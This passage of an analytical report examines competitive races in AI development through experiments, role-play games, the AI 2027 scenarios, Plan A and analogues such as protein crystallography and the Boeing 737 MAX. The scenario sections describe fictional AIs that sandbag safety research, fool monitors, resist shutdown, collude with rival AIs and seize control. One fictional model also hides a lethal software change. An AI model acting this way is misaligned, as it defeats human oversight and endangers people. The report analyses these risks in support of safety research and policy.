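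They also compared the results with an evolutionary model that adds a fourth strategy, in which a player starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival. At its standard settings, the model predicts that players will almost always choose Unsafe at maximum risks of 10% and 60%, and almost never at 90%. People's behaviour changed far less with the risk. The version of the model that best fits their behaviour assumes that players hardly respond to differences in earnings.

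The stakes may partly explain this. The prize of 100 points was worth £2, on top of a fixed £2 for taking part. Such small stakes could have made the players more reckless than real developers, because people may risk £2 more freely than a company would risk its future. They could also have made the players more careful, because winning matters far more to a company that expects the winner to take everything.

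A more serious limitation is that an Unsafe move endangered only the player who made it. The experiment therefore can't show whether a shared danger makes rivals slow down, the point on which Fudenberg and Koh's models differ from Tan's. Losing the game even gave a player some protection, whereas coming second wouldn't protect a developer from an AI takeover. At a maximum risk of 90%, a player who starts safe, falls half a step behind and then copies a constantly unsafe rival earns about 17 points on average, while the winner earns about 12.

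Every player also had a rival, and choosing Unsafe earned more in each round whatever the rival did. The experiment had no comparison group that worked alone, so it cannot show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition. The participants were 28 on average and had two minutes for each decision, whereas an executive has engineers, lawyers and a board to consult, and investors to satisfy.

### Language models in the same race

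A month later, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) reported how seven language models played the same game, each against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. People chose it 56% of the time, and the three Gemini models between 73% and 83%.

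The next table gives the share of Unsafe moves at each level of risk for five of the models and for the human players.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

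The Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, while the two GPT models' choices hardly changed. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but its moves depended much less on the rival's last move than people's did. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical predictor on each group's moves and measured how much it relied on each fact. The rival's last move carried 48% of the weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people on this measure, at 51%, although it chose Unsafe less than half as often as people did. GPT-5-nano's moves depended most on the gap between the companies.

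Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive to the models' prompt, at six levels from very cautious to very bold. From the most cautious description to the boldest, the share of Unsafe moves rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among human players, attitude to risk had made almost no difference. If companies let AI agents make development decisions, the wording of their instructions might matter as much as the choice of model.

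It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules 97% of the time, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected earnings only 17%. When the prompt spelled out the consequences of each move, its share of Unsafe moves rose from 52% to 61%, though the game had not changed. Larger models may keep track of the race better, but a low share of Unsafe moves is weak evidence of caution unless the model knows what the moves do.

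Pham and colleagues also ran races among three, four and five companies with the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Han and colleagues' model would lead us to expect a steady rise as companies join, but neither GPT model showed one. However, Pham and colleagues ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and number of companies. Adding a company also changed the earnings per round and the length of the prompt, so these races are a poor test of the effect of the number of companies alone.

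In these larger races, whether GPT-5-nano took more risks when behind depended on the prompt. With no description of the executive, it chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt described a bold executive, the order reversed, with 63% when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal comes from the rules of the game, since a company that has often chosen Unsafe is more likely to be in the lead. The same effect may explain the reversal in the human experiment.

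### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, examined what happens when training rewards a model for winning, whereas the models in the races above stayed the same. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions, and another language model played 20 people who chose between them. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the more popular version. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the reasons that the simulated people gave.

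The trained models generally became more popular, but they also made more false or harmful statements, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. El and Zou found this increase in false or harmful statements in 18 of their 20 comparisons across models, training methods and types of harm. After training by the second method, Qwen won 57.5% of its social media contests against its untrained self, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In the two exceptions, both involving Llama's social media posts, disinformation fell. With the second method, it fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, while the posts still became more popular.

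Many of the increases were small in absolute terms. After the same training, Llama's sales pitches misrepresented the product 2.6% of the time, up from 2.3%. The gain in popularity carried over to real people, who preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 56% of 925 comparisons.

The experiment illustrates how commercial pressure could produce misalignment without anyone deciding to cut safety work. Training rewarded messages that the audience approved of, whether or not they were true.

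El and Zou's study bears only indirectly on rivalry between two developers. In training, the competitors were two drafts by the same model, and nobody had to choose between testing a system and releasing it sooner. A company with no rivals might get the same result if it trained its model on customers' approval. The study did not include a comparison that would separate the effect of competing from that of seeking approval. Exaggerated sales pitches are also very different from an AI taking control, though a company that tolerates the first kind of fault under pressure may be slower to notice the second.

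### Role-played races between states and companies

Role-played games can include governments, negotiation and a disaster that everyone shares, which the laboratory game left out. But much of what happens in them depends on the judgement of the people who run them.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024 and drew lessons from them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn covers two years. The teams choose policies and divide their research effort, openly or in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens next. The most advanced technology in the game is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys this AI, a dice roll usually helps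 determine whether it is safe.

Most games had 8 to 12 players. Groups from AI companies played four games, and groups from think tanks or nonprofits played seven. Many of the others took place in courses or student societies. Five games were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance. These players knew far more about the dangers than the participants in the laboratory game, though they were not the people who decide when a leading company deploys a model.

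The players raced despite their knowledge. Those playing companies told governments how important safety was and then often neglected it, leaving safety research until advanced AI was almost within reach. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy a chance to wait, but no team ever delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns.

Often, several teams reached the most advanced AI on the final turn. Each then rolled to determine whether its system was safe, and one unsafe system was enough for a bad ending. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to prevent it from deploying, as Katzke and Futerman feared when they argued against a national project. Nuclear weapons were used in a few games.

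Good endings almost always followed coordination between rivals. Players had the best chance of one when they recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and reached an agreement with strict verification. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that such an agreement must often also guarantee each state's autonomy, so that neither side fears domination by the other. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with substantial research capacity defected. Even after a successful agreement, a final dice roll typically decided the ending.

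TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a later game in Paris, which a reporter watched. The 12 players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. When human-level AI came within reach, no team was spending anything on safety research. In the game's 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control and killed everyone.

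Such an ending is weak evidence of how likely a real disaster is. TIME points out that the rules assume extremely powerful AI will arrive within a few years and is very likely to be dangerous. The designers also made companies outpace governments unless the governments act early. The evidence consists of the recollections of three facilitators, who helped design the game, ran it and wrote the analysis. They had filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games.

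The refusal to delay is more informative, because the players made that choice themselves. But teams often had to decide on the final turn, when waiting meant giving up the win and there was no later turn to use the extra time. Alder, by contrast, would still exist after a three-month investigation, even if Birch had overtaken it. The players also lost nothing if humanity died out in the game.

Government officials have tried something similar. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he started a planning exercise across several government departments to prepare for AGI. In the White House Situation Room, officials tried to anticipate what the United States and China would do, and simulated competition between them to see how a race might develop. The details are classified, and Sullivan would not say how the exercise ended.

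## Written scenarios: a suspect AI, a short lead and a decision

The role-played games usually ended soon after a team deployed the most advanced AI. A written scenario can cover the years after such a decision and describe what each government, company and AI might do next. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario of this kind, written for the AI Futures Project. Its main rivals are two invented, government-backed companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China.

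### A 6–4 vote

By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain has an AI called Agent-4 that does AI research better than any person. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human, and makes a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. DeepCent, which narrowed the gap partly by stealing an earlier OpenBrain model, is two months behind. At its new pace, OpenBrain makes about eight years' worth of ordinary progress in two months.

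Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. A small part was meant to make it honest, but outside a narrow range of checkable claims, answers that only looked honest scored as well as honest ones. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare Agent-4 to a chief executive who wants profit and obeys regulations only because he must. OpenBrain is about to let Agent-4 design its successor, Agent-5, so Agent-4 has little reason to escape. It plans to make Agent-5 loyal to itself.

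OpenBrain's safety team has only circumstantial evidence of this. Agent-4 does better at some safety research when engineers add random noise to its workings, which suggests it has been holding back on purpose. Probes that read its internal activity often pick up thoughts about deception and AI takeover. The team also builds deliberately misaligned models and finds that the company's training would neither correct nor reveal them. Each finding has an innocent explanation. The probes give false alarms, Agent-4 has to think about deception when it does safety research, and the experiments show only that OpenBrain could miss misalignment.

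The team wants to stop using Agent-4 and return to its predecessor, Agent-3, to build something less capable that people can understand. After a leak to the press, the decision passes to a committee of company leaders and government officials. Those who want to stop argue that the whole project now depends on an AI that may be working against it. The others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind. The United States could pause and keep its lead only by sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or by reaching a last-minute treaty, and both seem extreme. The chief executive suggests a compromise that adds safety training and closer monitoring with almost no loss of speed. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

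In the alternative version, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. It has the same evidence, but public anger and the members' own fears have changed two votes. The outcome depends on which danger the committee wants proved. In the version where development continues, the majority accepts the threat from China as given but considers misalignment unproven, and the compromise lets it feel that it has responded to both. It also assumes that a treaty is out of reach, although China had approached American diplomats about arms control in August, without success.

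### If OpenBrain carries on

OpenBrain changes Agent-4's written rules and retrains it a little, and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4's aims have not changed, but it is now more careful. The weaker models that check its work flag some of its statements as suspicious. The safety team sends more urgent memos, but the company is already ignoring the earlier ones.

In November, Agent-4 completes Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. The older models that monitor Agent-5 either cannot understand it or are on its side. Agent-5 knows what evidence would alarm or reassure the committee, but it hardly needs to persuade anyone. The committee has already decided that things are probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is only a few months behind.

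China is now desperate for a treaty, partly because its own safety researchers have frightened its leader, and it offers unprecedented concessions. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why the United States should stop when it is winning. Aschenbrenner hoped that whoever was ahead would use part of their lead to work on safety, but in this version of the story OpenBrain's two-month lead in October was too short to allow a pause, and by November its three-month lead makes a pause seem unnecessary.

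During 2028, Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most of the government. It warns the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned, gives Beijing the same warning about the United States. Each government gives its AI more control over weapons and factories to keep up with its rival. In 2029, the two AIs propose a peace deal in which both countries replace them with a shared successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to benefit both nations but actually serves the two AIs that designed it. By then the economy and the armed forces run on robots, and in 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone.

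### If OpenBrain slows down

In the version where the committee votes to slow down, it first stops the copies of Agent-4 from sharing a memory, so they can no longer coordinate easily. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside experts, who question isolated copies about the same work. The copies contradict each other. OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 has been hiding discoveries that people could have used to control its successor, and shuts Agent-4 down.

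Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in plain English that researchers can read. It speeds up research about 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. The next version, Safer-2, is aligned, and in January 2028 it is about as capable as Agent-4 had been in October. The slowdown has therefore set OpenBrain back about three months, a month more than its lead. Alder faced the same choice, but the government rescues OpenBrain. The President has the five next-largest American developers sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's supply from 20% to 50%, compared with DeepCent's 10%.

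After OpenBrain recovers, DeepCent faces the same dilemma. It suspects that its own model is misaligned, but it cannot slow down without falling further behind. The Chinese leadership chooses a quick fix that seems promising to everyone in the room, but it fails. OpenBrain is still under pressure too. In February, the President rejects a compromise with China in favour of outright victory. In April, some researchers beg for more time to check Safer-4, the first superintelligence. OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind, and this time the AI turns out to be aligned.

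In July, DeepCent's AI secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 reports the offer to the White House, and the two AIs design Consensus-1 to enforce the bargain. China's leaders think they are signing a peace treaty. A few years later, their own AI helps overthrow them, and the world comes under a US-controlled government.

People survive in this version, but a small committee controls the AIs, and success depends on researchers solving alignment in about three months. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not recommend this scenario as a plan, though they think slowing down is the better of the two choices. Kokotajlo has since admitted that another weakness is that Agent-4 accepts its shutdown without resisting.

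### Three American companies a month apart

A sequel, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Steven, 2026), changes two main assumptions. OpenBrain has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists its shutdown. The sequel also makes alignment slightly easier, the American government more competent and AI persuasion more important, so the closer race does not explain every difference between the two stories.

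Steven expects closer rivals to put less effort into safety, but gives this little weight in the story because OpenBrain already used only 3% of its computing power for alignment in *AI 2027*. The closer race matters more because it brings powerful models to market sooner. A hospital network uses a NeuroMorph model to update its medicine-dispensing software, and the model removes a safety check to make the software run faster. The model recognises the danger but does not mention it, and four patients die. After public protests, Congress pays for safety research, and NeuroMorph raises its safety share from 4% to 9%. One reader of the sequel doubts this step because they think people would soon forget four deaths.

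More companies also produce a greater variety of AIs, which makes it more likely that at least one is aligned and that at least one is not. Elaris, which values its reputation for reliability, keeps its AI's reasoning readable after OpenBrain gives up readability for speed. Elaris falls behind, then uses NeuroMorph's research to build a faster model, Elara-3, which turns out to be aligned. When the evidence against Agent-4 leaks, Elaris and NeuroMorph merge, and the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. The experts conclude only that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, but the President shuts it down, partly because the country still has another leading AI to use.

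Agent-4 survives because people are divided. It expects OpenBrain, its developer, to act against it, so it lets Chinese spies steal a copy. DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese rival, then gives it computing power, and DeepCent's own misaligned AI becomes its ally. When China also stops using it, Agent-4 offers itself to governments that fear American domination. It tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American power, and that they need not trust it completely, only more than they trust Washington.

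The offer is effective because some of its claims are true. The United States is racing towards superintelligence, and countries without a leading AI would depend on it. Washington responds by offering other countries 15% of its AI computing power if they accept inspections, but this would still leave them dependent. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and begin using Agent-4.

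After that, Agent-4 gains from every quarrel, because frightened governments give it more control over their weapons. It spreads some of the stories that frighten them. Yet Agent-4 and DeepCent's AI estimate their chance of taking over at only 10%, and much of that depends on turning people against each other. When Iran attacks a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, the United States retaliates but goes no further. The two AIs conclude that they probably cannot provoke a wider war and ask for a deal.

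In both stories, the AI offers people what they already want, such as an advantage over an enemy or a reason not to stop, so it doesn't need irresistible powers of persuasion. Restraint between the rival governments therefore protects people both by slowing the race and by leaving a misaligned AI with less to offer.

### Would rival AIs fight, bargain or expose each other?

It might seem that rival AIs would keep each other in check. In all three endings, they come to terms instead.

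| Ending | AIs that make the bargain | What people are left with |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, carrying on | Two misaligned | Nothing |
| *AI 2027*, slowing down | One aligned, one misaligned | Earth and most of space, under American control |
| The 2026 sequel | One aligned, two misaligned | Earth and a quarter of space |

The two AIs might prefer a bargain because a war would destroy some of what they were fighting over. Suppose one AI would win with a probability of 70%, and the war would destroy a fifth of the total. The stronger AI can then expect 56% of the total from fighting, and the weaker one 24%. Both do better under any division that gives the stronger AI between 56% and 76%. Agreement is easier still if they want different things. DeepCent's AI cares little about Earth, so it would lose almost nothing by giving Earth away.

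The two AIs might still fight if one of them is gaining strength quickly. Suppose the stronger AI will have a 95% chance of winning next month. It will then refuse to leave its rival more than 24%, and could offer as little as 4%. The weaker AI does at least as well by fighting now, unless the stronger one can commit to a better offer. Agent-4 and DeepCent's AI are in this position at the end of the sequel, because Elara-3 will soon overtake them. They are also more willing to gamble than most people, because a very large prize can justify a high risk of destruction for them and they expect to become irrelevant if they do nothing.

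The AIs bind themselves by handing power to Consensus-1, a successor that will enforce the terms of their agreement. Neither side then has to trust the other, much as people accept a government that will stop their neighbours from robbing them. But to build it, the AIs must solve the alignment problem that people in the stories have struggled with. In the sequel, making enough chips that can run only Consensus-1 also takes nearly a year. During that time, the agreement depends on inspectors and on shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. Steven thinks such an agreement could plausibly collapse into world war.

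An aligned AI may get a poor deal. In the sequel, Elara-3 and the United States would probably win a war, yet they accept a quarter of space. Elara-3 wants to prevent deaths and, like the people it represents, prefers a smaller certain share to a gamble. The misaligned AIs know this and ask for more than their strength justifies. In *AI 2027*, Safer-4 gets a much larger share because it and the United States are more powerful.

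The remaining possibility is that one AI exposes the other. An aligned AI would want to do this, and its account would be easier to keep consistent because it would be true. A misaligned AI has less reason to inform on its rival. DeepCent's AI recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same, but the two can gain more by allying against people.

People also have to believe the accusation. When American diplomats in *AI 2027* warn that DeepCent's AI is misaligned and ask to examine it, the Chinese suspect a trick. They agree to run Safer-4's tests on their own machines, but the tests find nothing wrong, perhaps because DeepCent's AI has interfered. In the sequel, the mutual tests are more useful because a single government has authority over both American companies. Even so, Agent-4 removes evidence and casts suspicion on Elara-3. Exposure is therefore least likely to work between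 hostile countries, where a misaligned AI has the most to gain.

### Plan A: a slowdown that both countries can check

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the AI Futures Project describes what it thinks governments should do. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander, who also contributed to the plan, explains the reasoning in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

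The agreement has to work even if each country expects the other to cheat. The two governments take joint control of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Only a few companies design or make such chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. In the story, China agrees because it shares American worries about disruption and loss of control, and because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position.

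The limit on AI capability then rises at the same rate in both countries. In the mid-2030s, both countries pause when their AIs are about as capable as the most gifted people, and use them to work on alignment. These AIs may themselves be misaligned, so safety depends on containing them. They stay in guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries check what they do and report anything suspicious to people. Both governments can see what these checks find. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* points out that this fails if every AI in the data centre is misaligned, because they could all collude.

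Around 2040, once people are confident that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. The AIs may also bargain over their countries' different values. In *AI 2027*, the AIs bargain first, and only some of the people involved ever learn what the AIs agreed to.

The obvious way to cheat is a secret project. Alexander reports that the two governments could locate about 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. In a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes the plan's estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of it.

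The argument depends on the importance of computing power. A member of the team writes that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. If progress were proportional to computing power, the project would need 30 years to match one year of the laboratories' work. It could go faster by using published research, which is why the plan restricts improvements in algorithms and lets AI advance mainly through more chips. The team estimates a 10% chance that a secret project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the agreement would dissolve or weaken badly by then.

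These estimates also explain why the plan does not simply stop AI for 50 years. A long delay gives a secret project more time, makes a collapse more likely and allows chips and algorithms to improve until small laboratories could build dangerous AI. Alexander adds that other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, would continue in the meantime.

### What could go wrong with the plan

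If the agreement has an even chance of failing, what happens afterwards matters greatly. The researcher Tom Davidson calls the computing power that would build up under Plan A "dry tinder". Both countries would own far more chips than before, and if the rules broke down, they could quickly turn them all to the race. To guard against this, the plan would let each side destroy the chips the other had added since the deal. The chips could have built-in switches for this purpose, or the two countries could put their data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. The team is also interested in a version that would limit the number of chips instead of holding back algorithms.

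The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that a country that depended less on AI could use these switches to cripple its rival's economy. As with threats of sabotage, countries would also have no clear signal for when to act, because experts would probably disagree about whether a rival had begun a forbidden advance.

The agreement also has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode of the plan, Chinese regulators approve a new way for AIs to learn on the job, while American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree on a ban. The critic doubts that governments would put their economies at each other's mercy without knowing how they would settle such disputes. One of the plan's authors replies that open research, even with improvised diplomacy, would be better than the current situation, and invites suggestions for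 a better procedure.

China might not want the deal. It leads in electric cars, batteries, industrial robots and much else, and the same critic is unsure whether an American lead of about eight months in AI will last or be decisive. The plan's author accepts that China would have much less reason to agree if it caught up, though the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* adds that China might accept equality but not permanent second place, while the United States might insist on first place.

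Surveillance is another drawback. Inspectors need access to the machines that run most AI, and if the economy depends on AI, governments could see most of what people and companies do. The plan guarantees that some consumer use leaves no stored record, but that use accounts for a tiny part of total computing power. The author who replied says the plan would still work with much more private use, and argues that governments and companies could abuse AI more easily under most alternatives.

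Some critics would stop advanced AI development altogether. They doubt that anyone can safely contain millions of genius-level AIs for years, or they expect researchers to discover an algorithm so efficient that control over large data centres no longer matters. The team replies that past progress in algorithms has depended heavily on computing power, but it also treats a shutdown as a serious option that might even be better. It prefers Plan A mainly because it expects a complete halt to be unstable. The choice depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, the plan is unnecessary, and if it is too hard, the agreement will probably fail before researchers succeed.

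### How much weight the stories can bear

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next, starting again many times until the result seemed plausible. This method is good for finding gaps in an argument. A scenario writer has to decide who notices a dangerous AI, what evidence they have and what they would lose by switching it off, rather than just assume that someone would do so. *AI 2027* shows that a path to disaster can be coherent without anyone behaving absurdly.

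A written scenario does not show how likely its path to disaster is. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening. That does not make disaster unlikely, because it could also come by other paths.

Scenario writers also choose which way each decision goes. *AI 2027* includes both results of the 6–4 vote because its authors wanted to explore both. Steven let the treaty hold in the sequel largely because that branch was easier to work out than a world war. He tried other endings, ran into problems with them and was surprised to arrive at one so similar to the slowdown in *AI 2027*. The similarity might reflect something real about rival AIs or, as he admits, a lack of imagination. He also took the idea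 of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, so the two stories are not independent evidence that rival AIs would strike a bargain.

Kokotajlo found the sequel a little too fast and too optimistic, but took it seriously because similar things often happen in the group's role-playing games. The games reflect the group's own judgement, so they are a weak check on its stories. Richard Ngo, who helped improve Plan A, has criticised it for "selective optimism", because readers cannot easily tell which events its authors expect and which they only hope for.

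*AI 2027* has done well on some points so far. Astral Codex Ten credits it with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. But *AI 2027* based its forecasts up to 2026 largely on existing trends, and warned that the later part was much more speculative. It compared guessing the strategy of an AI more capable than people to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Its early success is therefore little evidence that the vote, the betrayal or the bargain would happen as described.

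The forecast dates have moved later. In *AI 2027*, superhuman AI researchers arrive in September 2027 and superintelligence follows within months. According to the sequel, 2027 was the team's most likely year when it published the story, but not its median estimate. By July 2026, the team's story of a world without an agreement had superintelligence arriving in 2030. The two dates are not strictly comparable, because 2027 was a most likely year and 2030 comes from a baseline scenario. In an August 2026 interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo still expected superintelligence within a few years.

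A slower pace would change the story more than a later start would. In the scenario, AIs take about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything, but *AI 2027* says this could plausibly take up to five times as long. A two-month lead is a sixth of one year but a thirtieth of five. Over five years, OpenBrain would probably have time to investigate Agent-4 for three months, fall a month behind and catch up again.

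## Races in other fields: aircraft, protein structures and nuclear weapons

No race to superhuman AI has finished yet, so evidence about finished races has to come from other fields. Scientists race to publish, manufacturers race to sell aircraft, and governments have raced to build weapons. These rivals had more at stake than the players in an experiment, and outsiders could later examine what they produced.

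### Rushed protein structures

Structural biology, in which researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, offers the closest thing to a measurement of how racing affects the care people take. A researcher grows crystals of a protein, fires X-rays at them and fits a model of the protein's atoms to the data. Better crystals and more rounds of fitting make the model more accurate, but they take time, and another laboratory may publish first. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), projects that come second are nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal, and their papers receive 21% fewer citations.

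In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where nearly all researchers deposit their finished structures. The archive calculates or checks how well each structure fits the data, so researchers can't inflate their own scores. Hill and Stein combined three of these scores into a quality index. They measured speed as the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the structure, which leaves out the slow work of growing crystals.

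Because they could not observe how much competition each team expected, they used a structure's predicted citations as a proxy, expecting the most promising proteins to attract the most rivals. They based the predictions on facts known beforehand, such as the protein's type, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it.

Hill and Stein's sample contained 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein, of which 16,215 came from ordinary university and company laboratories. Within this smaller group, they compared proteins at the 90th percentile of promise with those at the 10th. About 6% of the less promising proteins were in a race, meaning that a second team had already deposited its version when the first team's became public. The rate for the promising proteins was almost four percentage points higher. Laboratories finished the promising proteins about two and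 a half months sooner, or in 11% less time, and the resulting structures scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality. If the scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size moves a structure from the middle of the range to the bottom quarter.

### Competition or difficulty?

Any extra difficulty in solving promising proteins seems to explain little of the gap in quality. When Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of each protein, which predicts difficulty well, the gap shrank by only about a tenth. The gap also doesn't seem to come only from careless researchers choosing the most promising proteins, because a gap of about half a standard deviation remained between projects by the same lead researcher.

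The most useful comparison is with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for ordinary laboratories, so they have less to gain from being first. The table shows how work on the promising proteins differed from that on the less promising ones.

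| | Ordinary laboratories | Structural-genomics groups | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 2.5 months less | Nearly 2 months more | Over 4 months |
| Quality (standard deviations) | 0.7 lower | 0.3 lower | 0.4 |

If difficulty alone explained the fall in quality, the fall should have been the same for both kinds of team. Hill and Stein attribute the difference of 0.4 to competition. They consider this estimate conservative because the structural-genomics groups may also compete a little. However, the estimate depends on difficulty affecting both kinds of team equally, and the structural-genomics groups worked on smaller and less studied proteins on average.

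A more direct test gives a weaker result. Structures that turned out to be in a race took about five months less than others, but their quality was practically the same. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the rivals they expect, who may not be the ones that later appear in the archive. They therefore used the fact that human proteins attract more competition, probably because of their medical value. Human proteins are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and Hill and Stein estimate that this much extra competition shortens the work by two months and lowers quality by 0.2 standard deviations. Taken literally, this estimate implies that raising the chance of a race from zero to 100% would shorten a project by more than five years, but the average project takes less than two. The estimate is therefore much stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for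 its size.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told each of them, at random, that the chance of a rival team was either below 10% or above 90%. Those told a rival was likely expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They planned only 3.4% less checking overall, though they planned to cut back by 5% to 10% on repeating key experiments and running extra ones. Most of the time saved must have come from elsewhere, perhaps longer hours or putting other projects aside. A survey of 8,237 researchers across ten fields gave broadly similar results. Random assignment shows that the rival caused the difference, but the projects were imaginary and only about a tenth of the structural biologists contacted replied.

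A biologist who comes second loses some citations and perhaps a place in a better journal, and even this made laboratories hurry. The developers of superhuman AI may fear a much greater loss. They also have more to fear from their own mistakes, since a biologist who publishes a poor structure usually still gets the credit. Hill and Stein expect similar effects where researchers agree on which projects matter most, losing does them serious harm, and quality comes more from steady effort than from lucky breakthroughs. AI developers probably meet the first two conditions. Testing a model for faults takes steady effort, but nobody knows whether solving alignment will depend more on such effort or on breakthroughs.

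The biologists could also repair the damage, whereas people who had lost control to a misaligned AI could not spend years building a better one. Later teams of biologists solved many of the rushed protein structures again and closed about three quarters of the gap in quality. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

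### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing and Airbus are the two main makers of large airliners. When Airbus offered the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, Boeing responded by putting larger engines on its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had first certified the 737 in 1967. Airlines wanted the updated version, the 737 MAX. In November 2011, the Indonesian carrier Lion Air ordered 201 of them as part of the largest order in Boeing's history.

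The size and position of the new engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down automatically. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly even when the aircraft's angle was safe.

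Boeing wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training, which would make the aircraft cheaper for airlines to adopt. In June 2013, staff planned to describe the MCAS software as part of an existing system, partly to avoid extra training and stricter certification. Boeing did not classify the software as critical to safety, and most pilots did not know it existed. In 2015, an engineer questioned MCAS's reliance on a single sensor. When MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers about this test, and the rules did not require it to.

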